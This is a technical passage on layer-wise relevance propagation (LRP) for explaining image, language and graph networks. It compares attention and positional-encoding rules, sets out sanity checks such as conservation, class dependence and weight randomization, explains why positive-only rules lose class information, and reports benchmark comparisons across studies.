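Most of the improvement comes from the layer normalization rule. The attention rule alone slightly lowered one of the four results. Using both rules gave the best scores on all nine datasets in the paper, which also include tweets, dialogue, molecules and digits.

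Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on larger models. The first three columns in the next table give the area between the perturbation curves. The last column gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the most relevant token lay inside the answer, for Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that routes each token to a few of its sub-networks.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, SQuAD v2 |
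|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

On the vision transformer, switching the linear layers from LRP-ε to LRP-γ raised the score by 3.53, and adding the AttnLRP rules raised it by only another 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping the softmax in vision transformers if speed matters. They kept LRP-ε for language models because they saw no noise in those maps, and AttnLRP still improved the language models' scores considerably.

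The gain was largest on Mixtral, whose routing uses additional softmaxes and whose fully connected blocks multiply computed values together. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention, the share rose only from 0.91 to 0.94. The question-answering test assumes that the model uses only the answer text, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge isn't quite true.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a different ranking. It compares the relevance scores with the change in the output when one token at a time is removed. On BERT, an older language model, CP-LRP agreed with these changes better than AttnLRP for both SST and IMDB reviews. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's product rule could be more useful in the early ones.

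There are two suggested reasons for the softmax rule's errors. First, equal attention weights spread relevance over all the tokens, even though they may be only the softmax's default behaviour. Second, the rule relies on slopes at the current logits, which are a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed. However, CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP in tests that remove or restore many tokens in order, so the better choice depends on whether the user wants to predict the effect of removing one token or of changing many.

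You et al. also found a problem with the product rule, which can explain the same function differently depending on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying 2 by 3 first gives the factors relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying 3 by 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6. Treating the product as a single operation with three factors would give 8 to each.

The reference for this example is the set of leave-one-out scores, which don't depend on the grouping. Removing any one factor changes the output by 24, so the three scores add up to 72, and no method that conserves the output can match them.

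The grouping matters in linear attention, which omits the softmax and can multiply either queries and keys first or keys and values first. In small linear-attention models trained on handwritten digits, the two groupings gave scores that were not fully correlated. In standard attention, the softmax comes between the two products and fixes their order, so this result doesn't show that ordinary transformers have the same ambiguity.

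### Positional encodings

Attention ignores the order of tokens unless the network supplies positional information. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods lose relevance because they assign none to this information.

Some models add a position vector P_i to the token's embedding E_i, the vector that represents the token itself. The positional part then gets the share it would have in any other sum:

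R(P_i) = P_i / (P_i + E_i + ε) · R_i

If the token embedding is 3 and the position vector is 1 at one entry, a relevance of 8 there splits into about 6 for the token and 2 for its position. The same rule works whether the network learned the position vectors or takes them from fixed sine and cosine functions.

Rotary encoding, which the LLaMA models use, instead rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation is a matrix product, so AttnLRP's product rule gives half the relevance to the rotation matrix:

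R(rotation_i) = ½ R(query_i) + ½ R(key_i)

The method collects this positional relevance separately in every layer, then adds up the positive parts, along with the positive parts of the embedding's relevance. The individual rules conserve relevance, but the final scores leave out all the negative relevance and no longer add up to the output.

Bakish and colleagues compared three versions by restoring the most relevant tokens first:

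| Version | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | LLaMA 3-8B, next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.559 |
| Positional relevance only | 0.771 | 0.374 | 0.557 |
| Both | 0.796 | 0.377 | 0.562 |

The gains from adding positional relevance are small, and the table has no margins of error. On DeiT, a vision transformer, adding it improved results for all three model sizes in the test that removes the least relevant patches first. In the test that removes the most relevant patches first, it did worse than AttnLRP in half of the cases.

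Positional relevance alone does about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues consider surprising. With rotary encoding, however, a token's positional relevance is half the relevance of its own query and key, so a high score can mean that attention involving the token mattered, whether or not its position did. Moving the token and measuring how the output changes would show whether its position mattered.

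The way of adding up the relevance may also explain part of the gain. Without the separate positive sums for each layer, the score on film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. A fairer comparison would use a version of AttnLRP that adds up positive relevance in the same way.

### Rules for operations instead of layers

Every new kind of layer seems to need another rule, and someone has to connect that rule to each model. With Zennit, a widely used LRP library for PyTorch, users assign rules to layer types and may have to merge or split layers that don't fit. Lee and Millan Arias say LXT needs an adapted copy of each model's code, and they list versions for Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers.

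The program DynamicLRP uses the computation graph that PyTorch already records for calculating gradients. Each node is one operation, and DynamicLRP looks up the rule for it. It starts at the output and processes a node once relevance has arrived from every later operation that used the node's result. At a residual connection, it therefore waits for the relevance from both branches.

The user doesn't have to change the model or write a configuration for it. A new architecture needs extra work only if it contains an operation without a rule. The same program ran on Mamba, which processes sequences without attention, and on Whisper, a speech recognition model.

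DynamicLRP's convenience didn't reduce faithfulness in the published tests. On VGG, it had an ABPC of 1.77, compared with 1.69 for a specialized implementation, and the results on a vision transformer were equivalent. For questions from SQuAD v2, the most relevant token was in the answer 93.70% of the time on RoBERTa-large and 95.06% on Flan-T5-large. The practical tests covered models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, far fewer than the 7 billion of the smaller LLaMA 2 model.

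Working with single operations also has a drawback, because the right rule can depend on an operation's purpose. For the division by the spread in layer normalization, the rule should treat the denominator as a constant, but a division elsewhere may combine two quantities that should both receive relevance. If the rule for products splits relevance equally, the result also depends on how the model's code groups the factors.

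## Checking a map and the rule that produced it

Adding up a few numbers is enough to find some of the mistakes in an LRP map, but others only show up after hundreds of extra runs of the network. It makes sense to start with the quick checks: the sum of relevance in each layer, the share left to biases, and the effect of tiny changes to the input. Next come tests of whether the map depends on the class and on the network's weights. Tests that remove features or compare the map with outlines of objects come last because they need many images.

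### Sums, biases and tiny changes

The relevance in each layer, plus the relevance assigned to biases so far, should add up to the starting score. Rounding explains very little of any difference. On 200 photographs, the largest relative error that Gibaru and Nyiri found for any rule on VGG-16 was about one in a million, so an error of 1% suggests that the cause is the rule or the code. When the total grows, the cause is usually LRP-αβ without a fallback. When it shrinks, the cause is usually a large ε or the use of z+ at neurons with only negative contributions. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, z+ lost a median of 45% of the score this way.

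The sum of absolute values is also worth checking, because large positive and negative relevances cancel in an ordinary sum. A steep rise in this total from one layer to the next, like the one from 6 to 22 in the small network under LRP-0, shows where these large relevances appear, and that is a good place to switch to LRP-γ or z+. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 and the fallback passed the ordinary sum check, but its median absolute total was 21 times the score.

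The share left to biases is the total relevance absorbed by the biases, divided by the score. Using VGG-16 and the same photographs for each rule, Gibaru and Nyiri reported shares of 92% with LRP-0, 32% with LRP-αβ and 16% with z+, so the share depends heavily on the rule. When it is large, the colours on the map account for little of the score. Spreading the biases' share over the pixels would make the pixels' total relevance equal the score, but the map would be no more informative.

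Gibaru and Nyiri measured sensitivity to tiny changes by adding very faint noise to 40 photographs, computing each map again, and dividing the total absolute change by the total absolute relevance. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.00001, at least hundreds of times smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. VGG-16's score changed by a median of 0.000005, but the noise switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs on or off and changed the winning value in 2,785 max-pooling blocks.

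| Rule | Median change in the map |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.5% |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1, with fallback | 0.073% |
| z+ | 0.06% |
| Node-wise rule with Hebbian weights | 0.11% |

The result fits the jumps that LRP-0 makes when a ReLU crosses its threshold. Any of the other rules can still jump when a different value becomes the largest in a max-pooling block.

A test of a map's stability should compare the change in the map with the change in the model's output. Stability alone proves little, since a program that drew the same map for every input would pass a stability test. A map can also be right to change sharply, because, as Higgs and colleagues point out, small changes in the input really do have large effects near a tipping point in the climate.

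### Dependence on the class

Computing a second map for another class takes one more backward pass. The rank correlation between the two maps is 1 when both put the pixels in the same order. Gibaru and Nyiri compared the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up on 50 photographs, ranking pixels by absolute relevance. The correlation was 0.76 for LRP-0 and 1.00 for each of the other five rules they tried.

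The runner-up is often a similar class, such as another breed of dog, so some agreement between the maps is reasonable. It is safer to include a class unrelated to the winner and to keep the signs of the relevance values. However, *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gives an example that class similarity can't explain. It used z+ on VGG-16 to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph. With both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 difference between them (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371.

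The usual cause is a rule that keeps only positive contributions in every layer. Sixt and colleagues also explain why this happens, and their argument is the strongest criticism of such rules.

### Why positive-only rules lose the class

In each layer, the z+ rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative fractions. Each column lists the shares of one upper neuron's relevance that go to each lower neuron. The finished map is therefore the starting relevance multiplied by a series of non-negative matrices.

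Sixt and colleagues prove that such a product approaches a matrix of rank one as the number of layers grows. A rank-one matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. Multiplying it by any relevance vector v gives

Cv = c (γᵀv)

The part in brackets is a single number, so the result is always a multiple of c, whatever relevance the upper layers pass down. Software rescales a map before displaying it, so the picture stays the same apart from a possible change of sign.

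The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of the first matrix point in several directions and span a cone. The next matrix can only mix those columns with non-negative weights, so the new columns lie inside the same cone. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Under these conditions, the cone narrows at every step until only one direction is left.

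The small network shows one such step. Under z+, h1 sends all its relevance to x₁, while h2 sends half to each input. Suppose more layers followed below, with the same fractions:

| Steps down | Where one unit from h1 ends up | Where one unit from h2 ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.875, 0.125) |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (0.999, 0.001) |

The class affects the map only through how it divides relevance among neurons such as h1 and h2. After ten steps, it makes almost no difference which of these neurons the relevance started at, so the class has almost no effect on the map.

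Signed rules respond more strongly to changes in the relevance of upper-layer neurons. If one unit of relevance moves from h2 to h1, the z+ scores of the inputs change by 0.5 and −0.5, while the LRP-0 scores change by 5.5 and −5.5. LRP-γ with γ = 1 falls between them, at about 1.2 and −1.2. A rule that preserves the influence of the upper layers can therefore also amplify the opposing values that make a map noisy, while rules that suppress this noise also suppress information about the class.

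The theorem assumes infinitely many layers, so it doesn't establish how closely relevance converges in a real network. Sixt and colleagues measured this by placing random relevance vectors at a chosen layer, propagating them downward and comparing the directions of the results. They tested a small network for CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images. On the two large networks, every modified backward rule they tried except DeepLIFT converged towards a single direction. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although it has negative fractions and the theorem doesn't cover it. With α = 5, convergence on ResNet-50 was still considerable. Much larger values of α prevented convergence but gave noisy maps. They don't count LRP-0 among the modified rules, because it equals gradient × input on these networks and doesn't converge.

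DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it keeps positive and negative relevance separate but converts each into the other at negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this conversion, DeepLIFT converged too.

A map that has converged still depends on the image and on the weights of the lower layers, which determine the fraction of relevance each neuron receives. It can show which parts of the image the network responded to, but not why the network predicted this class rather than another.

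### What contrastive starts and composite rules recover

A contrastive start puts positive relevance on one class and negative relevance on another. This cancels what the two classes' maps share and leaves the part that has not yet converged. If the product of matrices had exactly rank one, the result would still be a multiple of c, so a contrastive start couldn't help. Gu and colleagues used z+ in nearly every layer and still separated zebras from elephants this way, so convergence in their networks can't have been complete.

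A composite strategy acts earlier, using a signed rule in the fully connected layers, where the class has its main effect. This rule determines how much relevance each location in the top convolutional layer receives. Convolutions mix only neighbouring locations. Sixt and colleagues note that filters covering a single location confine the convergence to that location, and that convergence across the image is slower with overlapping filters than with fully connected layers. Relevance assigned to the dog's location in the top convolutional layer therefore tends to stay on the dog. The composite map shows which object supports the class, but if the convolutional layers use z+, the fine pattern within the object may still be the same for every class.

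This works less well on ResNet-50. It has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers have just 7 × 7 locations, so a few overlapping filters are enough to mix most of the image. Sixt and colleagues found considerable convergence there even with a composite strategy. Anyone who uses a composite strategy on such a network should still compare maps for different classes.

### Randomizing the weights

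In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more drastic test, which replaces the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below, and so on to the first layer, computing a new map each time. The network's answers become meaningless, so a map that explains them should change. Researchers often measure the change with structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and is 1 for identical pictures. High similarity after the upper layers have become random is a bad result.

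Adebayo and colleagues reported a failure only for guided backpropagation, whose maps stay the same when the last layer is random. Sixt and colleagues found that many more methods fail, including LRP with positive-only rules, deep Taylor decomposition and Rectified Gradient. With the z+ rule, a random last layer sometimes gives a negative score, which flips the colours of an otherwise unchanged map. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured similarity with and without inverting the map, and kept the higher value.

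*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), criticized this kind of test. Several members of the group had helped develop LRP. The group observed that rankings from weight randomization disagree with rankings from tests that remove features, and gave two reasons to distrust the randomization rankings.

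One problem with the randomization test is that it favours noisy maps, such as the speckled ones LRP-0 produces, over smoother ones. A map whose neighbouring pixels are unrelated has little structure that could survive randomization, so it gets a low similarity score, which counts in its favour whether or not the map explained anything.

The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves the values below them unchanged. A neuron with a large value is likely to contribute strongly even through random weights. In the small network, h1 has a value of 1 and h2 a value of 4. If their output weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, h2 makes the larger contribution 84% of the time. h3 contributes nothing, whatever its weight. A correct map of the randomized network would therefore often resemble the original map, so even a perfect explanation method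 wouldn't reach a similarity of zero.

These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by small differences in similarity. But a map that stays practically identical when the last layer changes is still faulty, because the last layer determines the class. Neither objection applies to the comparison between classes, because the network keeps its trained weights.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) reports the same mismatch: many modified rules are insensitive to changes in the weights yet do well when parts of the image are covered. It explains the insensitivity by how the maps align with the input as relevance passes down. Because this explanation doesn't require non-negative matrices, it covers guided backpropagation and Rectified Gradient, which the rank-one theorem doesn't.

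### Removing features

One measure of faithfulness is ABPC, the area between the curve for removing the most relevant features first and the curve for removing the least relevant first. It is close to zero for a random ranking. On a deep image network, a low score often comes from using LRP-0 in every layer.

Removing a feature is difficult because a network needs a value for every input, so we have to replace the feature's value with another. Suppose the inputs of the small network range from 0 to 3. We can compare replacing each input with 0 and with 1.5. The original output is 6.

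| Replacement value | Output without x₁ | Output without x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 5 |

Replacing x₂ with 0 more than doubles the score, so x₂ counted against it, which agrees with the sign in the LRP-0 map, (14, −8). Replacing x₂ with 1.5 lowers the score, so x₂ counted in its favour, as in the z+ map, (4, 2). Both replacements are valid, but the first compares the input with no signal and the second with a moderate signal, so the test can favour either rule depending on the replacement.

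In photographs, black patches add sharp edges that the network may never have seen in training. Kohlbrenner and colleagues instead used average pixel values from the training set. For their ABPC test, Gibaru and Nyiri blurred patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Blurring avoids hard edges but preserves colours and rough shapes. It barely changes a smooth patch of sky, so the test may understate the patch's importance if the network relies on its colour. Gibaru and Nyiri also ran a test that keeps only the most relevant pixels, once on a black background and once on a blurred copy of the photograph. Using two replacements shows whether a ranking of rules depends on the replacement chosen.

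Replacing pixels with the value that a method treats as neutral also biases the test towards that method. LRP-0 gives no relevance to an input of zero, so replacing pixels with zero favours it. In a network that subtracts the average colour from its inputs, a pixel set to zero has the average colour, not black.

Higgs and colleagues warn against changing one variable at a time in weather data. Pressure, temperature and wind constrain one another, so changing one alone can create an impossible atmosphere, and a network's response to that may be a poor guide to how it treats a real one. They suggest changing physically connected groups of variables together.

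Removal tests can also miss a map's failure to distinguish between classes when a photograph contains a single object. Covering the object lowers the score of almost any class that depends on it, so a map can do well by marking the object, whichever class it was computed for. In Gibaru and Nyiri's tests, z+ tied for the best ABPC even though it ranked the pixels in practically the same order for the runner-up class. Photographs with two objects from different classes would reveal this failure.

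### Comparing the map with object masks

A localization test measures how much relevance falls on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues divide the positive relevance inside the object's bounding box by all the positive relevance in the image:

μ = R_in / R_total

A large object makes it easy to get a high μ, the share of positive relevance inside the object's box. A weighted version corrects for this by dividing μ by the fraction of the image that the box covers. If a box covers 10% of the image and contains 30% of the positive relevance, μ is 0.3 and the weighted score is 3. A map that spreads relevance evenly gets a weighted score of 1, which serves as a baseline. Scores near 1 often come from using LRP-0 in a deep network. They can also come from using LRP-αβ in every layer on photographs with several objects, because it marks all of them.

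The test assumes that the network relies on the object. If a network recognizes ships by the water around them, a correct map marks the water and gets a poor score. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this assumption by covering either the box or everything outside it and comparing the effects for the same covered area. Covering the object lowered the network's score more, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption on average, but a single low score for a map can still reflect what the network relies on rather than a fault in the map.

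### Sparse and clean-looking maps

Sparseness depends only on the numbers in the map, so one can raise it without using the network, either by deleting the weaker half of the pixels or by putting all the relevance on one pixel chosen at random. On VGG16 in the ImageNet-S50 benchmark, speckled gradient × input maps were sparser than the smoother z+ maps.

A clean appearance is no better as evidence of what the network used. Guided backpropagation draws sharp outlines that don't change when the last layer's weights are randomized. A map from a chain of positive-only rules can add up to the score, stay steady under noise and cover the object neatly, yet be the same for every class. But an LRP-0 map may look like static even though it divides the score exactly as the active part of the network computed it. People judge a map by whether it marks what they would look at, which may not be what the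 network used.

### Comparisons on image networks

Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to measure whether composite strategies improve on a single rule. For CaffeNet, a relatively shallow image network, they used about 10,000 PASCAL VOC photographs, which often contain several classes each. For VGG-16, they used the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, which have one labelled class each.

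| Rules | CaffeNet, weighted score | VGG-16, weighted score | VGG-16, μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 2.716 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat rule at the input | 2.598 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-αβ throughout, α = 2 | 1.843 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| LRP-αβ throughout, α = 1 | 1.486 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 2.128 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Even map | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

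On CaffeNet, both composites do much better. On VGG-16, the advantage depends on the settings and the measure. The composite with α = 1 ties with LRP-αβ at α = 2 on the weighted score, and does slightly worse than both uniform versions of LRP-αβ on μ.

LRP-0 beats LRP-αβ on CaffeNet but comes last on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the poor result to the depth of VGG-16, which has 21 layers by their count, compared with 13 in CaffeNet. Another difference is that the PASCAL photographs contain several objects, which puts a rule that marks all of them at a disadvantage.

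Gibaru and Nyiri's 2026 comparison uses one rule throughout VGG-16, so it doesn't include a composite strategy. They measured ABPC on 200 photographs and localization on 200 photographs of cats and dogs. Their localization score is the share of absolute relevance that falls on the animal.

| Rule | ABPC | Relevance on the animal |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.736 |
| z+ | 0.431 | 0.816 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1, with fallback | 0.431 | 0.855 |
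| Node-wise rule with Hebbian weights | 0.419 | 0.785 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.329 | 0.642 |
| Sinkhorn with negative contributions | 0.427 | 0.820 |
| Random map | −0.001 | 0.577 |

z+ and LRP-αβ tie on faithfulness, with no clear difference between them on individual photographs, while LRP-αβ localizes best. The animals fill about 58% of the image on average, so even the random map gets 0.577.

LRP-0 is barely better than random on ABPC but clearly better than random on localization. The two measures treat signs differently. The ABPC test ranks patches by the sum of their signed relevance, and positive and negative relevance in an LRP-0 map largely cancel within a patch. The localization score uses absolute values, so nothing cancels. The low ABPC therefore shows that the patch totals are a poor guide to which patches matter, but it does not show that LRP-0 puts its strongest pixels in random places.

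### Comparisons on graphs and on a physical system

The order is almost reversed on graph networks, which process points connected by lines, such as proteins that interact. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, built artificial graphs where they knew which nodes determined the label. The signal was in a central node and its neighbours in "hub" graphs, a connected group of five nodes in "pathway" graphs, a chain of five nodes with increasing strength in "cascade" graphs, and a single node in "needle" graphs. For each type, they generated 300 graphs and trained a network with three graph layers. The table gives the average share of absolute relevance on the true nodes.

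| Rule | Hub | Pathway | Cascade | Needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.164 |
| LRP-γ | 0.975 | 0.913 | 0.883 | 0.223 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.845 | 0.683 | 0.594 | 0.213 |
| z+ | 0.592 | 0.570 | 0.556 | 0.229 |

In the first three types, the strongest node was always a true one under LRP-ε and LRP-γ, but under LRP-αβ and z+ it was a true one in only 60% to 64% of the graphs. Five of the twelve nodes in a pathway or cascade carry the signal, so a map that spread relevance evenly would put 0.42 of it on the true nodes. The share under z+ isn't far above that.

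Much of the gap may come from the data. The node values vary around zero, and in half of the graphs the signal consists of negative values. Higgins and colleagues' version of z+ replaces negative inputs with zero, so in those graphs it can't give the signal nodes any relevance. VGG-16 has the same problem only at its first layer, because ReLUs make all its hidden values non-negative.

The needle column reflects the networks more than the rules, because a rule can't reveal a signal that a network has only partly learned to use. The networks in this comparison classified only 80% of the needle graphs correctly. In another part of the same paper, with a network that classified all of them correctly, LRP-ε gave the true node a share of 0.651, four times as much as in this comparison.

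Higgs and colleagues used the governing equations of the Lorenz-63 system to calculate a reference for each family of methods. For LRP, the reference is each variable's value times the exact derivative of the forecast with respect to that variable. They compared the methods' scores with the references by sign, most influential variable, order of variables and size. Methods generally matched the reference for their own family well, with correlations in size between 0.86 and 0.99, except for LRP-αβ with α = 1, which fell outside this range.

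They also correlated each rule's scores with gradient × input on the trained network:

| Rule | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε and LRP-γ | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

They used LRP-αβ only in the layer next to the output layer and LRP-ε in the others. Changing the rule in that one layer was enough to produce this gap.

The physical reference is gradient × input calculated from the true equations. The comparison therefore favors rules that approximate gradient × input, provided that the network has learned the right derivatives. The network hadn't learned them equally well everywhere. In the stable regions of the system, where forecasts were most accurate, the explanations matched the physics least well. A poor match there may be due to what the network learned, even if the rule describes the network correctly.

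### Why the rankings disagree

The networks on which LRP-0 or LRP-ε does well are shallow. The graph networks have three graph layers and the Lorenz-63 network has three hidden layers, so opposing contributions have few layers in which to grow. In VGG-16, they pass through 16 layers of weights. LRP-0 still beat LRP-αβ at localization on CaffeNet, whose depth is between these.

The tasks also differ in how much negative relevance matters. On a photograph of one object, a rule can rank patches well without any evidence against the class. A forecast depends on the balance between processes that push a variable up and those that push it down, and Higgs and colleagues argue that favouring one side distorts this balance. Their comparison is also the only one of these that scores the sign of the relevance directly. ABPC measures only the order of the patches, and the scores on the animal photographs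 and the artificial graphs use absolute values.
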